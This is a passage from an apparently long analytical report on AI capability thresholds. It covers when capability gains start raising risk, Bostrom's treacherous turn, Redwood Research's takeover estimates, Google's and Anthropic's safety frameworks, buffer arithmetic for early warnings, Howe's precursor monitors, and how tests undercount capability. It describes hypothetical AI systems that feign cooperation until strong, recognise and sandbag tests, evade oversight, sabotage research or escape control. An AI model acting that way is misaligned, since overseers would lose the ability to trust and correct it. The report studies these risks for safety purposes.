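The last term is zero until x reaches k, and beyond that point it raises risk by more than further gains in capability lower it. A forecaster who measures levels 0 to 5 finds risks of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. These figures are the same whether k is 5 or 8, but risk returns to its starting value at level 7.5 if k is 5 and at level 12 if k is 8. The forecaster can conclude only that k is at least 5.

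Real bends may be less abrupt. If the harmful term starts small and grows gradually, a precise enough measurement might detect it early. Measuring the right thing also helps. A forecaster who had tracked how often models rounded to decimal places would have known why the Sig Figs score was falling. Similarly, some jumps in ability that had looked sudden appeared gradual under finer scoring.

New prompting and training methods can also change how performance varies with model size. In the task Into the Unknown, a model has to choose which of two facts would help to answer a question. With the ordinary prompt, PaLM's score fell from 50% at the smallest size to 37% at the largest. When Wei and colleagues included one worked example with its reasoning written out, the score rose from 47% to 83%, so the same models can get worse or better with size depending on the prompt. On a task that asks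 models to copy a sentence exactly, mistakes included, McKenzie and colleagues saw a steeper decline in two series of models fine-tuned to be more helpful. The later spread of reinforcement learning, which raised OpenAI's capability scores while loss barely moved, is a much larger example, and no curve fitted to earlier models could have reflected it.

The experiments show that a trend can reverse after holding over several sizes of model, but they do not show that reversals are common. The organisers were looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, and they still gave no grand or second prizes, partly because many entries did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences. The models are also old and weak by current standards.

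### Good behaviour from weak systems

A different argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, concerns systems that understand their own situation. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a future in which driverless vehicles and military robots sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make them smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a closed environment. The system behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers release it, and it turns on them.

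Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls the level at which greater intelligence starts to make an AI more dangerous a pivot point, and the change in behaviour a treacherous turn. A weak AI with goals that people would oppose does best by cooperating, since they can still switch it off. Greater intelligence makes it better at cooperating, until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The AI does behave safely up to that point, but it does so because it is weak, so its safety record is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

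Bostrom also describes a version that needs no early plan to deceive. In it, developers give an AI the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time the AI can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at this as it improves. Eventually it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more fully. Its goal has not changed, but it lacked this option when it was weaker.

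Several assumptions support the conclusion. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher Danaher identifies three in Bostrom's wider case for doom: that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that a superintelligence would probably want to acquire resources, including those people need, whatever its goal was. The deceptive version of the turn also assumes that the AI plans ahead, realises that people are testing it, and can deceive them for longer than a human could. The electrode version does not need deception if the AI is already too strong to stop.

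Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism, a reply to the claim that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists say humans know too little to infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Bostrom's argument similarly implies that people cannot infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems so. Danaher, who is sympathetic to concern about AI, thinks this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people a further reason to share his worry. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of safety, no behavioural test could justify releasing a powerful system.

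The strength of the argument depends on how well an AI can hide its intentions. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is treacherous, and that a safe system always passes their test. If a treacherous system also always passes, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. If a treacherous system fails half the time, one pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.01%. Good behaviour is therefore worthless as evidence only if concealment is nearly perfect from the time the AI first has something to conceal. However, the 0.01% figure assumes that the tests are independent, and an AI that can recognise one test may recognise all ten, or deliberately do badly on some so that testers underestimate its abilities.

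Some critics now argue that language models are already general AI systems and are plainly not biding their time, so Bostrom's story does not describe the AI that people have built. That is a reasonable point about current models, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, because Bostrom's argument also predicts cooperation before the pivot. Bostrom's argument shows that a run of good behaviour is not enough to locate the pivot. It leaves open whether any pivot exists, and whether other evidence, such as a model's written reasoning, would reveal one.

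### A range too narrow to aim for

Even if people could not find the upper limit exactly, they might manage to stop safely below it. Carlsmith's idea of a sweet spot rests on this hope. The sweet spot begins when AI becomes capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to build AI safely, judge how risky it is, and hold back when necessary. It ends when AI could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place. The plan is to stay between these two points as long as possible and use the time for a great deal of AI-driven safety work. A pause at that stage would achieve more than an earlier one, since the AI could do much of the work.

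Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether people will be able to benefit from such a range. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it becomes very useful for safety, in which case the range would not exist. The range might exist but be narrow compared with the speed of progress. People might also reach it but fail to get useful work out of the AI, or fail to recognise that they were in it. He adds that a plan to race towards the brink and brake at the last second "justifiably" invites scepticism.

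Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes very useful for safety research when it can finish tasks that take a person one week, and becomes too dangerous at four weeks. That range spans two doublings, so at the four-month doubling time on METR's plot, models would pass through it in eight months. A company that aimed for the middle, at two weeks, would miss the range if it had underestimated the lower edge or overestimated the upper edge by more than a factor of two.

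Joe Rogero, a critic of plans to have AI solve the alignment problem (the problem of making AI pursue what people intend), thinks the range is probably useless. He quotes a colleague who does not know whether it exists but expects it to be small and impossible to reach safely with current tools. Rogero himself argues that an AI doing safety research has to work out how to reconcile competing aims, because human instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities. An AI that is good at this, and that spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, will probably notice that its own aims differ from those of its developers. It may then ask why it should help them. Rogero also expects the leading companies to go straight past the range in pursuit of greater capability.

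Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that his hopes do not depend on the AI failing to notice that it is misaligned. Even if it notices, people might get useful work from it by limiting what it can do and checking the results. He agrees that AI capable of taking over all safety research could probably also take over the world if it were misaligned and people deferred to it. But he argues that weaker AI could still do a lot of helpful work, which would in effect give human researchers far more labour for making the next systems safe.

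Greenblatt also questioned the assumption that the AI would be misaligned. He argued that it may be much easier to align a system that is only just good enough to take over the research than one that is vastly superhuman. His standard for alignment is that the AI should not scheme against people and should really try to do what they want on open-ended tasks that are hard to check, which is less demanding than sharing human values in full. He thinks it plausible that developers could meet this standard with effort, or even by default, though he considers scheming more likely at this level of capability than in weaker systems.

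Rogero answered that nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong. In his view, partial progress on alignment makes a powerful system hardly any safer until the problem is very nearly solved. The two disagree mainly about how much partial progress helps. If it helps a lot, effort can raise the upper edge of the range, and Carlsmith makes the same point about countermeasures. The upper edge stays where it is if partial progress helps little, and people then have to stop within a narrow range. Neither of them has measured how wide the range is. Rogero gives a good reason to distrust any plan that requires stopping at an exact level, but he gives no reason to think every plan requires this.

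Carlsmith adds that different uses may have different ranges. AI might be able to help countries negotiate and verify agreements at a lower capability level than alignment research requires. If so, people could get some of the benefit while staying further from the upper edge.

### One crossing or several

There may not be a single crossing. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three separate reasons why risk rises. More capable AIs are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, partly because they can do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. People also give them more work, more access and less supervision, because doing so is productive. And they can do more harm with the opportunities they get.

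The last of these has its own stages. An AI in normal use might quietly weaken a company's computer security or spoil its safety research. A more capable one might escape the company's control. To take over, it would then need to outcompete humanity, which is harder still. Sabotage could therefore be a serious danger at a capability level well below the one at which takeover is. The company largely controls the level of access, and can keep it low even for a very capable model.

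Redwood Research expects strategic deception to become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, substantially before the total risk is as bad as a 3% chance of AI takeover. That would provide a warning period in which some AIs were inclined to deceive but could not yet do much damage. The prediction is less likely to hold if models keep reasoning in text that people can read. Deception might then become plausible only once AI was already very powerful, although Redwood Research considers such worlds much safer overall.

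It also offers rough guesses of the risk at three levels, assuming that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

| Effect of AI on AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Full automation | 25% |

Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain. The numbers also leave out any risks that the same AIs would reduce, so they can be used to set a capability threshold but not to locate the crossing point. Suppose a government will accept a risk of at most 1%. If risk rises smoothly between the first two rows (as a straight line on logarithmic scales), it reaches that limit when AI makes research about 5 times as fast. If the guesses are all four times too low, the limit comes at 3 times, and if they are four times too high, at about 9 times. People whose risk estimates differ by a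 factor of 16 would therefore set thresholds that differ only by a factor of three, because the risk climbs so steeply. The same steepness makes it dangerous to set the threshold too high. A government that set it at 5 times, using guesses that were four times too low, would be accepting a risk of 4%.

### Limits without a known crossing

People who think the crossing cannot be located in advance still propose limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted MIRI's agreement, write that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose a conservative limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²².

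This limit does not depend on a forecast of where danger begins. When Scher and colleagues proposed it, several models already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly five times. People had used models trained at that scale without a catastrophe, which is evidence that the point of no return lay higher.

That evidence goes out of date, however. Each year, better algorithms and data allow developers to train a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ operations, and the gain could be large by the time an agreement took effect. A fixed compute limit would then allow models that nobody had tried when governments agreed to it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and let governments change the limits later. They accept that this demanding proposal would forgo beneficial capabilities.

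*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes a deadline instead of a ceiling. Key safety, security and governance measures should be ready by the time AI agents are strong at doing research and engineering on their own, because several dangers might quickly become severe once AI does much of AI development. Such a deadline can be used without knowing exactly where the crossing is, as long as the crossing does not come much earlier. For some risks it might, since a model could help someone make a weapon well before it could run a research project alone, and safeguards against that would arrive too late.

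## The view that an approaching crossing can be detected in time

On the third view, developers choose a level of concern, which is the capability level that no model should reach without stronger safeguards. They set an alert threshold below it, leaving a safety buffer between the two, and test often. When a model reaches the alert threshold, they use the remaining time to study it and prepare the safeguards. This approach does not require anyone to predict, years ahead, when a model will become dangerous.

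Developers still need to know roughly where the level of concern is, how fast models are approaching it, and how long the safeguards will take to build. They also need tests that can detect when models are getting close. But their estimates can be wrong by a few months, or by a factor of two, if the buffer is large enough to cover the error.

### Google's levels and alerts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) shows how a company might organise the search for an approaching crossing. It centres on critical capability levels. To set one, Google's staff trace the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the smallest set of capabilities it would need. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale,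 compared with a world without generative AI.

This resembles a crossing point because it compares risk with a baseline. But the definition covers only the harm that a capability adds in particular attack scenarios, not any harm it prevents elsewhere. A model could therefore reach a critical level while still reducing risk overall.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Of the two so far, one covers the same kinds of weapon and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

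A model at an alert threshold may reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment, whereas a model at a tracked or critical level may already be dangerous without safeguards. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It fully assesses a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The time between full assessments therefore depends on the release schedule.

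In these tests, Google tries to use the scaffolding and computing power that outsiders are likely to use, because some of them may work harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability. For AI research, however, Google does not expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does, so it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer between the alert and the critical level no longer seems adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert. It may also move the alert closer to the critical level if a model has set off the alert but still seems far from that level, with acceptable risks.

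The second kind of revision is reasonable when the alert was set in the wrong place, but it also lets a company respond to an unwelcome alert by moving it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading lab to do something like this if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. He would rather companies honoured their thresholds even then.

Google describes its alerts as only "marginally" earlier than the critical levels and does not say how much earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they prompt safeguards before the risk is severe. But the reviewer finds some of the definitions too vague. The two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. It is also unclear which tests would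 show that a model had reached the stealth level, which the reviewer considers arguably the most important to get right. A model that can recognise and evade oversight could also defeat the tests behind every other alert.

Google defines its first critical level for AI research as a model that has been used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. Nobody can confirm this until the acceleration has happened, so a timely alert has to rely on some other measurement.

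### Tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asks which capabilities should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. He calls these tripwire capabilities. Each belongs to an "if-then commitment": if a model has the capability, the company will delay it unless certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly cause enormous damage. His rough standard is a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. He also looks for capabilities whose safeguards are hard to build, because a company can adopt an easy safeguard as soon as a risk seems possible. He discounts damage that society would quickly learn to prevent. An AI that was very good at fraud might not qualify, since the first cases would lead banks to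 invest in better detection.

He proposes six tripwires. Two concern AI help with chemical and biological weapons, one covering help to non-experts and the other help to state programmes with moderate resources. Two concern cyberattacks. The last two are a dramatic improvement in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. He leaves out some other capabilities because one of the six would be an early sign of them. For example, an AI that could automate research in many fields would probably do so first in AI research.

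To make a tripwire testable, Karnofsky pairs it with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. That would be slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the task requires, such as answering questions about laboratory methods. A model that fails those questions is probably well short of the tripwire, because a model that could guide the amateur should be able to answer them. But a model that answers them all may still be unable to guide an amateur through the task.

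Tests that are easy to run can therefore reassure people about weak models, but they cannot show that a strong model is dangerous. Even the limit eval leaves some doubt, because success in a controlled setting may not carry over to the real world. Karnofsky argues that developers should still assume a model that passes it may well have the tripwire capability, because no practical test is left that could show otherwise.

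### When to test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last assessment. Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by how much extra training compute the old methods would have needed to produce it. If a better algorithm makes a model perform as well as one trained with four times the compute, that counts as a fourfold increase. The second trigger was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

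Anthropic's staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely available techniques. They also had to forecast informally how much the test results would rise before the next round. If they could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. If the model was only just below the threshold, the officer in charge could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the next test.

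As an early marker for automated AI research, Anthropic tested for an easier ability, which was completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model could not do this, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for AI research ruled out. If it could, the company would begin testing for the full thresholds and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready.

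Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer. The company dropped both in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently "the precise buffer" a company should require.

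### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, and a company tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. Suppose also that outsiders, through better elicitation, could get a model to finish tasks twice as long as the company's tests suggest.

In the worst case, the best model is just below the alert threshold on the day of a test and passes it the next morning. The company finds out three months later and then spends six months on safeguards. Models improve for nine months in total, which is 2.25 doublings. The company has to add one more for elicitation:

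buffer = (3 + 6) / 4 + 1 = 3.25 doublings

Since 2^3.25 is about 9.5, the alert must be set at about 1/9.5 of the level of concern. If that level is a task that takes a 40-hour week, the alert should be set at a little over four hours.

If capability doubles every two months instead, the buffer becomes (3 + 6) / 2 + 1 = 5.5 doublings, or a factor of about 45, so the alert should be set at about 53 minutes.

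A company that set its buffer for the slower pace and didn't notice the change would run out of time. After setting aside one doubling for elicitation, it would have 2.25 doublings left, which models would now cover in four and a half months. If three of those months passed before the next test, the company would have only six weeks left to do work that takes six months.

A company can shrink the buffer it needs by testing more often or by building safeguards in advance.

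| Plan | Buffer if capability doubles every 4 months | Buffer if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Test every 3 months, 6 months for safeguards | 9.5 times | 45 times |
| Test every month, 6 months for safeguards | 6.7 times | 23 times |
| Test every 3 months, safeguards already built | 3.4 times | 5.7 times |

Building the safeguards early helps far more than testing often, especially when progress is fast, but it is not always possible. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the level in question.

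The pace of progress is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a company had started from a four-month doubling time, the low end would call for a buffer of about 15 times and the high end about 215 times.

The wider the buffer, the more a warning depends on the kind of extrapolation it was supposed to replace. The two alerts in the example give similar notice, since tested capability would reach the level of concern 13 months after the first and 11 months after the second. But the second relies on models that can manage only 53 minutes of work to warn of what models will do when they can manage a week of work.

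The calculation also assumes smooth growth. A new model can be much better than the last one, and a single large jump could cross the whole buffer between two tests. Testing by effective compute, as Anthropic did, protects against this better than testing on a fixed schedule. But if a company tests only after each fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for elicitation and the time that safeguards take.

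### Warnings from inside the model

The tests so far measure what a model can do. A model's internal workings may give earlier warning, because some abilities depend on simpler components that form first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scored such signs as forecasts in small language models, measuring how early each appeared, how well it predicted the timing, and how often it was a false alarm.

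Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues had seen this ability improve suddenly during training. It depends on a simpler component, a previous-token head, that tracks which token came just before. Howe set an alarm to go off when this component reached a certain strength.

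He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction emerged after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The order in which the alarms went off almost perfectly matched the order in which induction emerged, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training.

Howe gave training loss the advantage of a trigger level chosen with hindsight, but it only matched the other indicator at ranking the runs, with a correlation of 0.977. Its median lead was just 50 steps, so it detected the ability at about the time the ability appeared. Comparing the two indicators on correlation alone would not have shown this difference.

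Howe then committed in advance to the prediction that induction would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs on models with a different width and less repetition in their training text, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

To count false alarms, Howe needed runs in which induction could not emerge. He produced some by removing all repetition from the training text and others by using single-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of them. He then designed a language to provoke false alarms. Knowing the previous token was useful in this language even without induction, so models developed the precursor whether or not they could go on to learn induction. The simple precursor gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could not form.

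A rule that required both the precursor and the first traces of copying behaviour to appear at the same check gave no false alarms. In 10 trap-language runs that did develop induction, the rule ranked the runs perfectly by when induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Both parts were necessary, because the early traces of behaviour also gave some false alarms on their own, and in the original 30 runs they contained no information about timing. Companies that test only behaviour may therefore get false alarms or no indication of timing.

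### Why quiet monitors failed

Howe's other experiments concerned grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. He used data from 466 runs. One monitor combined several measurements, and he tuned it to give false alarms in no more than 5% of the runs where the network never learned the rule. On ordinary runs it worked well, with a median lead of 10,400 steps.

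This monitor avoided many false alarms partly by using context, including the overall size of the network's weights. In ordinary runs, networks learn the rule only when their weights are within a certain range, so the monitor ignored networks outside it. Howe then tested the monitor on networks trained by methods that held the weights outside that range. These networks learned the rule anyway, and the monitor's lead time collapsed because its use of context suppressed correct alarms. A simpler monitor that ignored context still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but in other experiments it was prone to false alarms.

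AI companies constantly change their training recipes, sometimes in major ways, as with the growth of reinforcement learning. A monitor calibrated on one generation of models may therefore fail on the next, and the failure would be hard to notice because a working monitor also raises no alarm when there is nothing to detect. Howe partly addressed this problem by limiting the alarm to a range of weight sizes derived from an understanding of how grokking works, instead of fitting the range to past runs. The monitor still gave 12,400 steps of warning.

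Howe's fixed rule for induction also failed when he changed the recipe enough. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap between precursor and ability 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule still held, with the alarm typically coming about 84% of the way to the ability's emergence across 80 runs. Howe does not know why, but a version of this rule was right in all five new runs.

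There are good reasons to doubt that the method would work on frontier models soon. Researchers know the precursor of induction but not those of most dangerous abilities. Howe could train dozens of models on a single graphics card, including some he had deliberately made incapable, but a frontier lab trains its largest model once and has no incapable copies on which to count false alarms. The precursor came first in seven public sets of larger models, with up to about a billion parameters, but those models could not show whether it predicts when induction appears in an individual run.

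The notice would also be short. If a training run lasts 90 days, a dangerous ability appears at the end, and Howe's proportion holds, the warning would come about two weeks before the ability appears. That is enough time to stop the run, but far too little to build safeguards that take six months.

### Compared with extrapolation

Extrapolation and early warning overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest.

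| | Extrapolation | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| What people need to know | The level of concern, and a trend that continues until models reach it | The level of concern, the current pace, how long safeguards take, and a sign that comes first |
| How much notice it gives | Often a year or more | Months with a large buffer, or part of a training run with an internal precursor |
| How it usually fails | The trend bends or changes pace | The test misses the ability, or models cross the buffer before safeguards are ready |

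Both methods require an estimate of the level of concern, which early warning does not provide. Early warning only allows the estimate to be less accurate. If the true level might be a quarter of the company's estimate, the company can add two doublings to its buffer, which raises it from about 9.5 times to 38 times in the slower example. A company with no estimate cannot calculate a buffer.

Early warning works better than extrapolation when the pace of progress changes. Suppose the level of concern is ten doublings away. A forecaster who assumes four months per doubling expects models to reach it in 40 months, but if each doubling takes two months, they reach it in 20. A company that tests every three months would see scores rising too fast within a test or two, and could correct its buffer long before models reached that level. If the safeguards take years to prepare, however, extrapolation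 is more useful, because no practical buffer gives that much notice.

A missed warning is also harder to notice than a bad forecast of test scores. Anyone can check the forecast against the next model and soon see that it was wrong, but when a warning is missed, the system appears to be safe. This matters most for the deceptive systems in Bostrom's argument.

For a capability that helps first and harms later, a rise in risk may be another warning sign. In the earlier six-level example, people who could measure risk at level 3 would know that they had passed the turning point while there was still one level left before the crossing, and they would not have needed to predict either one.

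Google's staff use reports of incidents after release to inform their assessments. These reports could reveal a rise in common harms such as fraud, but they cannot give timely warning of a rare catastrophe, because the first incident may be the one that people wanted to prevent.

### The zone of ambiguity

The main criticism from practice is that a model can approach a threshold without anyone knowing whether it has crossed it. When Anthropic (2026) restructured its policy in February, it reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it.

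Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". Karnofsky's one-sided tests leave this ambiguity, and slower studies did not resolve it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

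Although Anthropic was unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold, it treated them as though they had and adopted stronger safeguards, as its earlier policy required. In that sense the early-warning system worked. Anthropic had also expected a crossed threshold to help it persuade other developers and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made its case to them weak.

Anthropic also said it made the change because the political climate had turned against regulation and because it believed that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. The episode is therefore good evidence that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but weaker evidence that early warning cannot work, because Anthropic would have faced the same political and practical problems even with a perfectly clear warning.

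The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also began publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

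Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's justifications was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. An alert threshold is less useful if the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to find that the model is still below it, particularly when the result is ambiguous.

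Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. They worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive on closer study, mainly because of the added transparency. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company will not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold.

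Later versions of Anthropic's policy show how hard it is to define even one threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted in version 3.4 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also consider it met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The July revision specified that a large speedup from AI does not count if other factors slow progress by the same amount. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

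METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised a related objection to an earlier risk report, arguing that Anthropic's case missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. An alarm tied to full automation could come too late. Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

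METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted figures that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR added that much of the evidence withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations.

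On 10 November, in documents for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. It also disclosed that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Benchmark trends are lagging indicators here because the research that produces a better model is finished before anyone can test the model. If Anthropic did raise the alarm in time, it was only because the policy allowed it to count a forecast as a crossing.

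Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop, because under version 3.4 the company commits to delay its most capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up.

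## How much capability tests miss

People need to know what current models can do, whether they hope to forecast the point at which AI risk reverses, watch for its approach or only recognise it afterwards. A test score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or further training.

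Tests miss some of what a model can do for three main reasons. Testers may give the model poor tools or stop it too early, someone may find a better way to use it after its release, or the model may do badly on purpose. Testers can fix poor tools by spending more, but they have to guess what other people will invent later, and they may not notice when a model is deliberately doing badly.

### Stopping a model too early

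Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, because tokens cost money. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more.

*More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how the number of tokens allowed per task affects the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. The earlier buffer calculation allowed only one doubling for elicitation.

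The 14-hour figure is a slight extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. AISI also reports that two models well above the trend, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller token limit. Testers cannot measure the full ability of such models without harder tasks, however many tokens they allow.

A token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks most likely to show that a model is close to a dangerous level. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

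The size of the gain depends on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models higher token limits on five other benchmarks and let them submit more than one answer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
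| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual token limits on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already high, so raising them made little difference. On HealthBench, a limit more than 600 times higher had almost no effect. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This would explain why the gap is so large in hacking.

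In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone breaking into a computer gets such feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, but a real user without feedback would have to work out which answer to trust. The scores without feedback therefore somewhat overstate what that user would get.

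### Poor scaffolding

Scaffolding can matter as much as tokens. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites Apollo Research's forecasting study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Starace then ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds, giving five models the same questions with each. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The other two make it write a plan first, and one of them adds a separate role that reviews progress.

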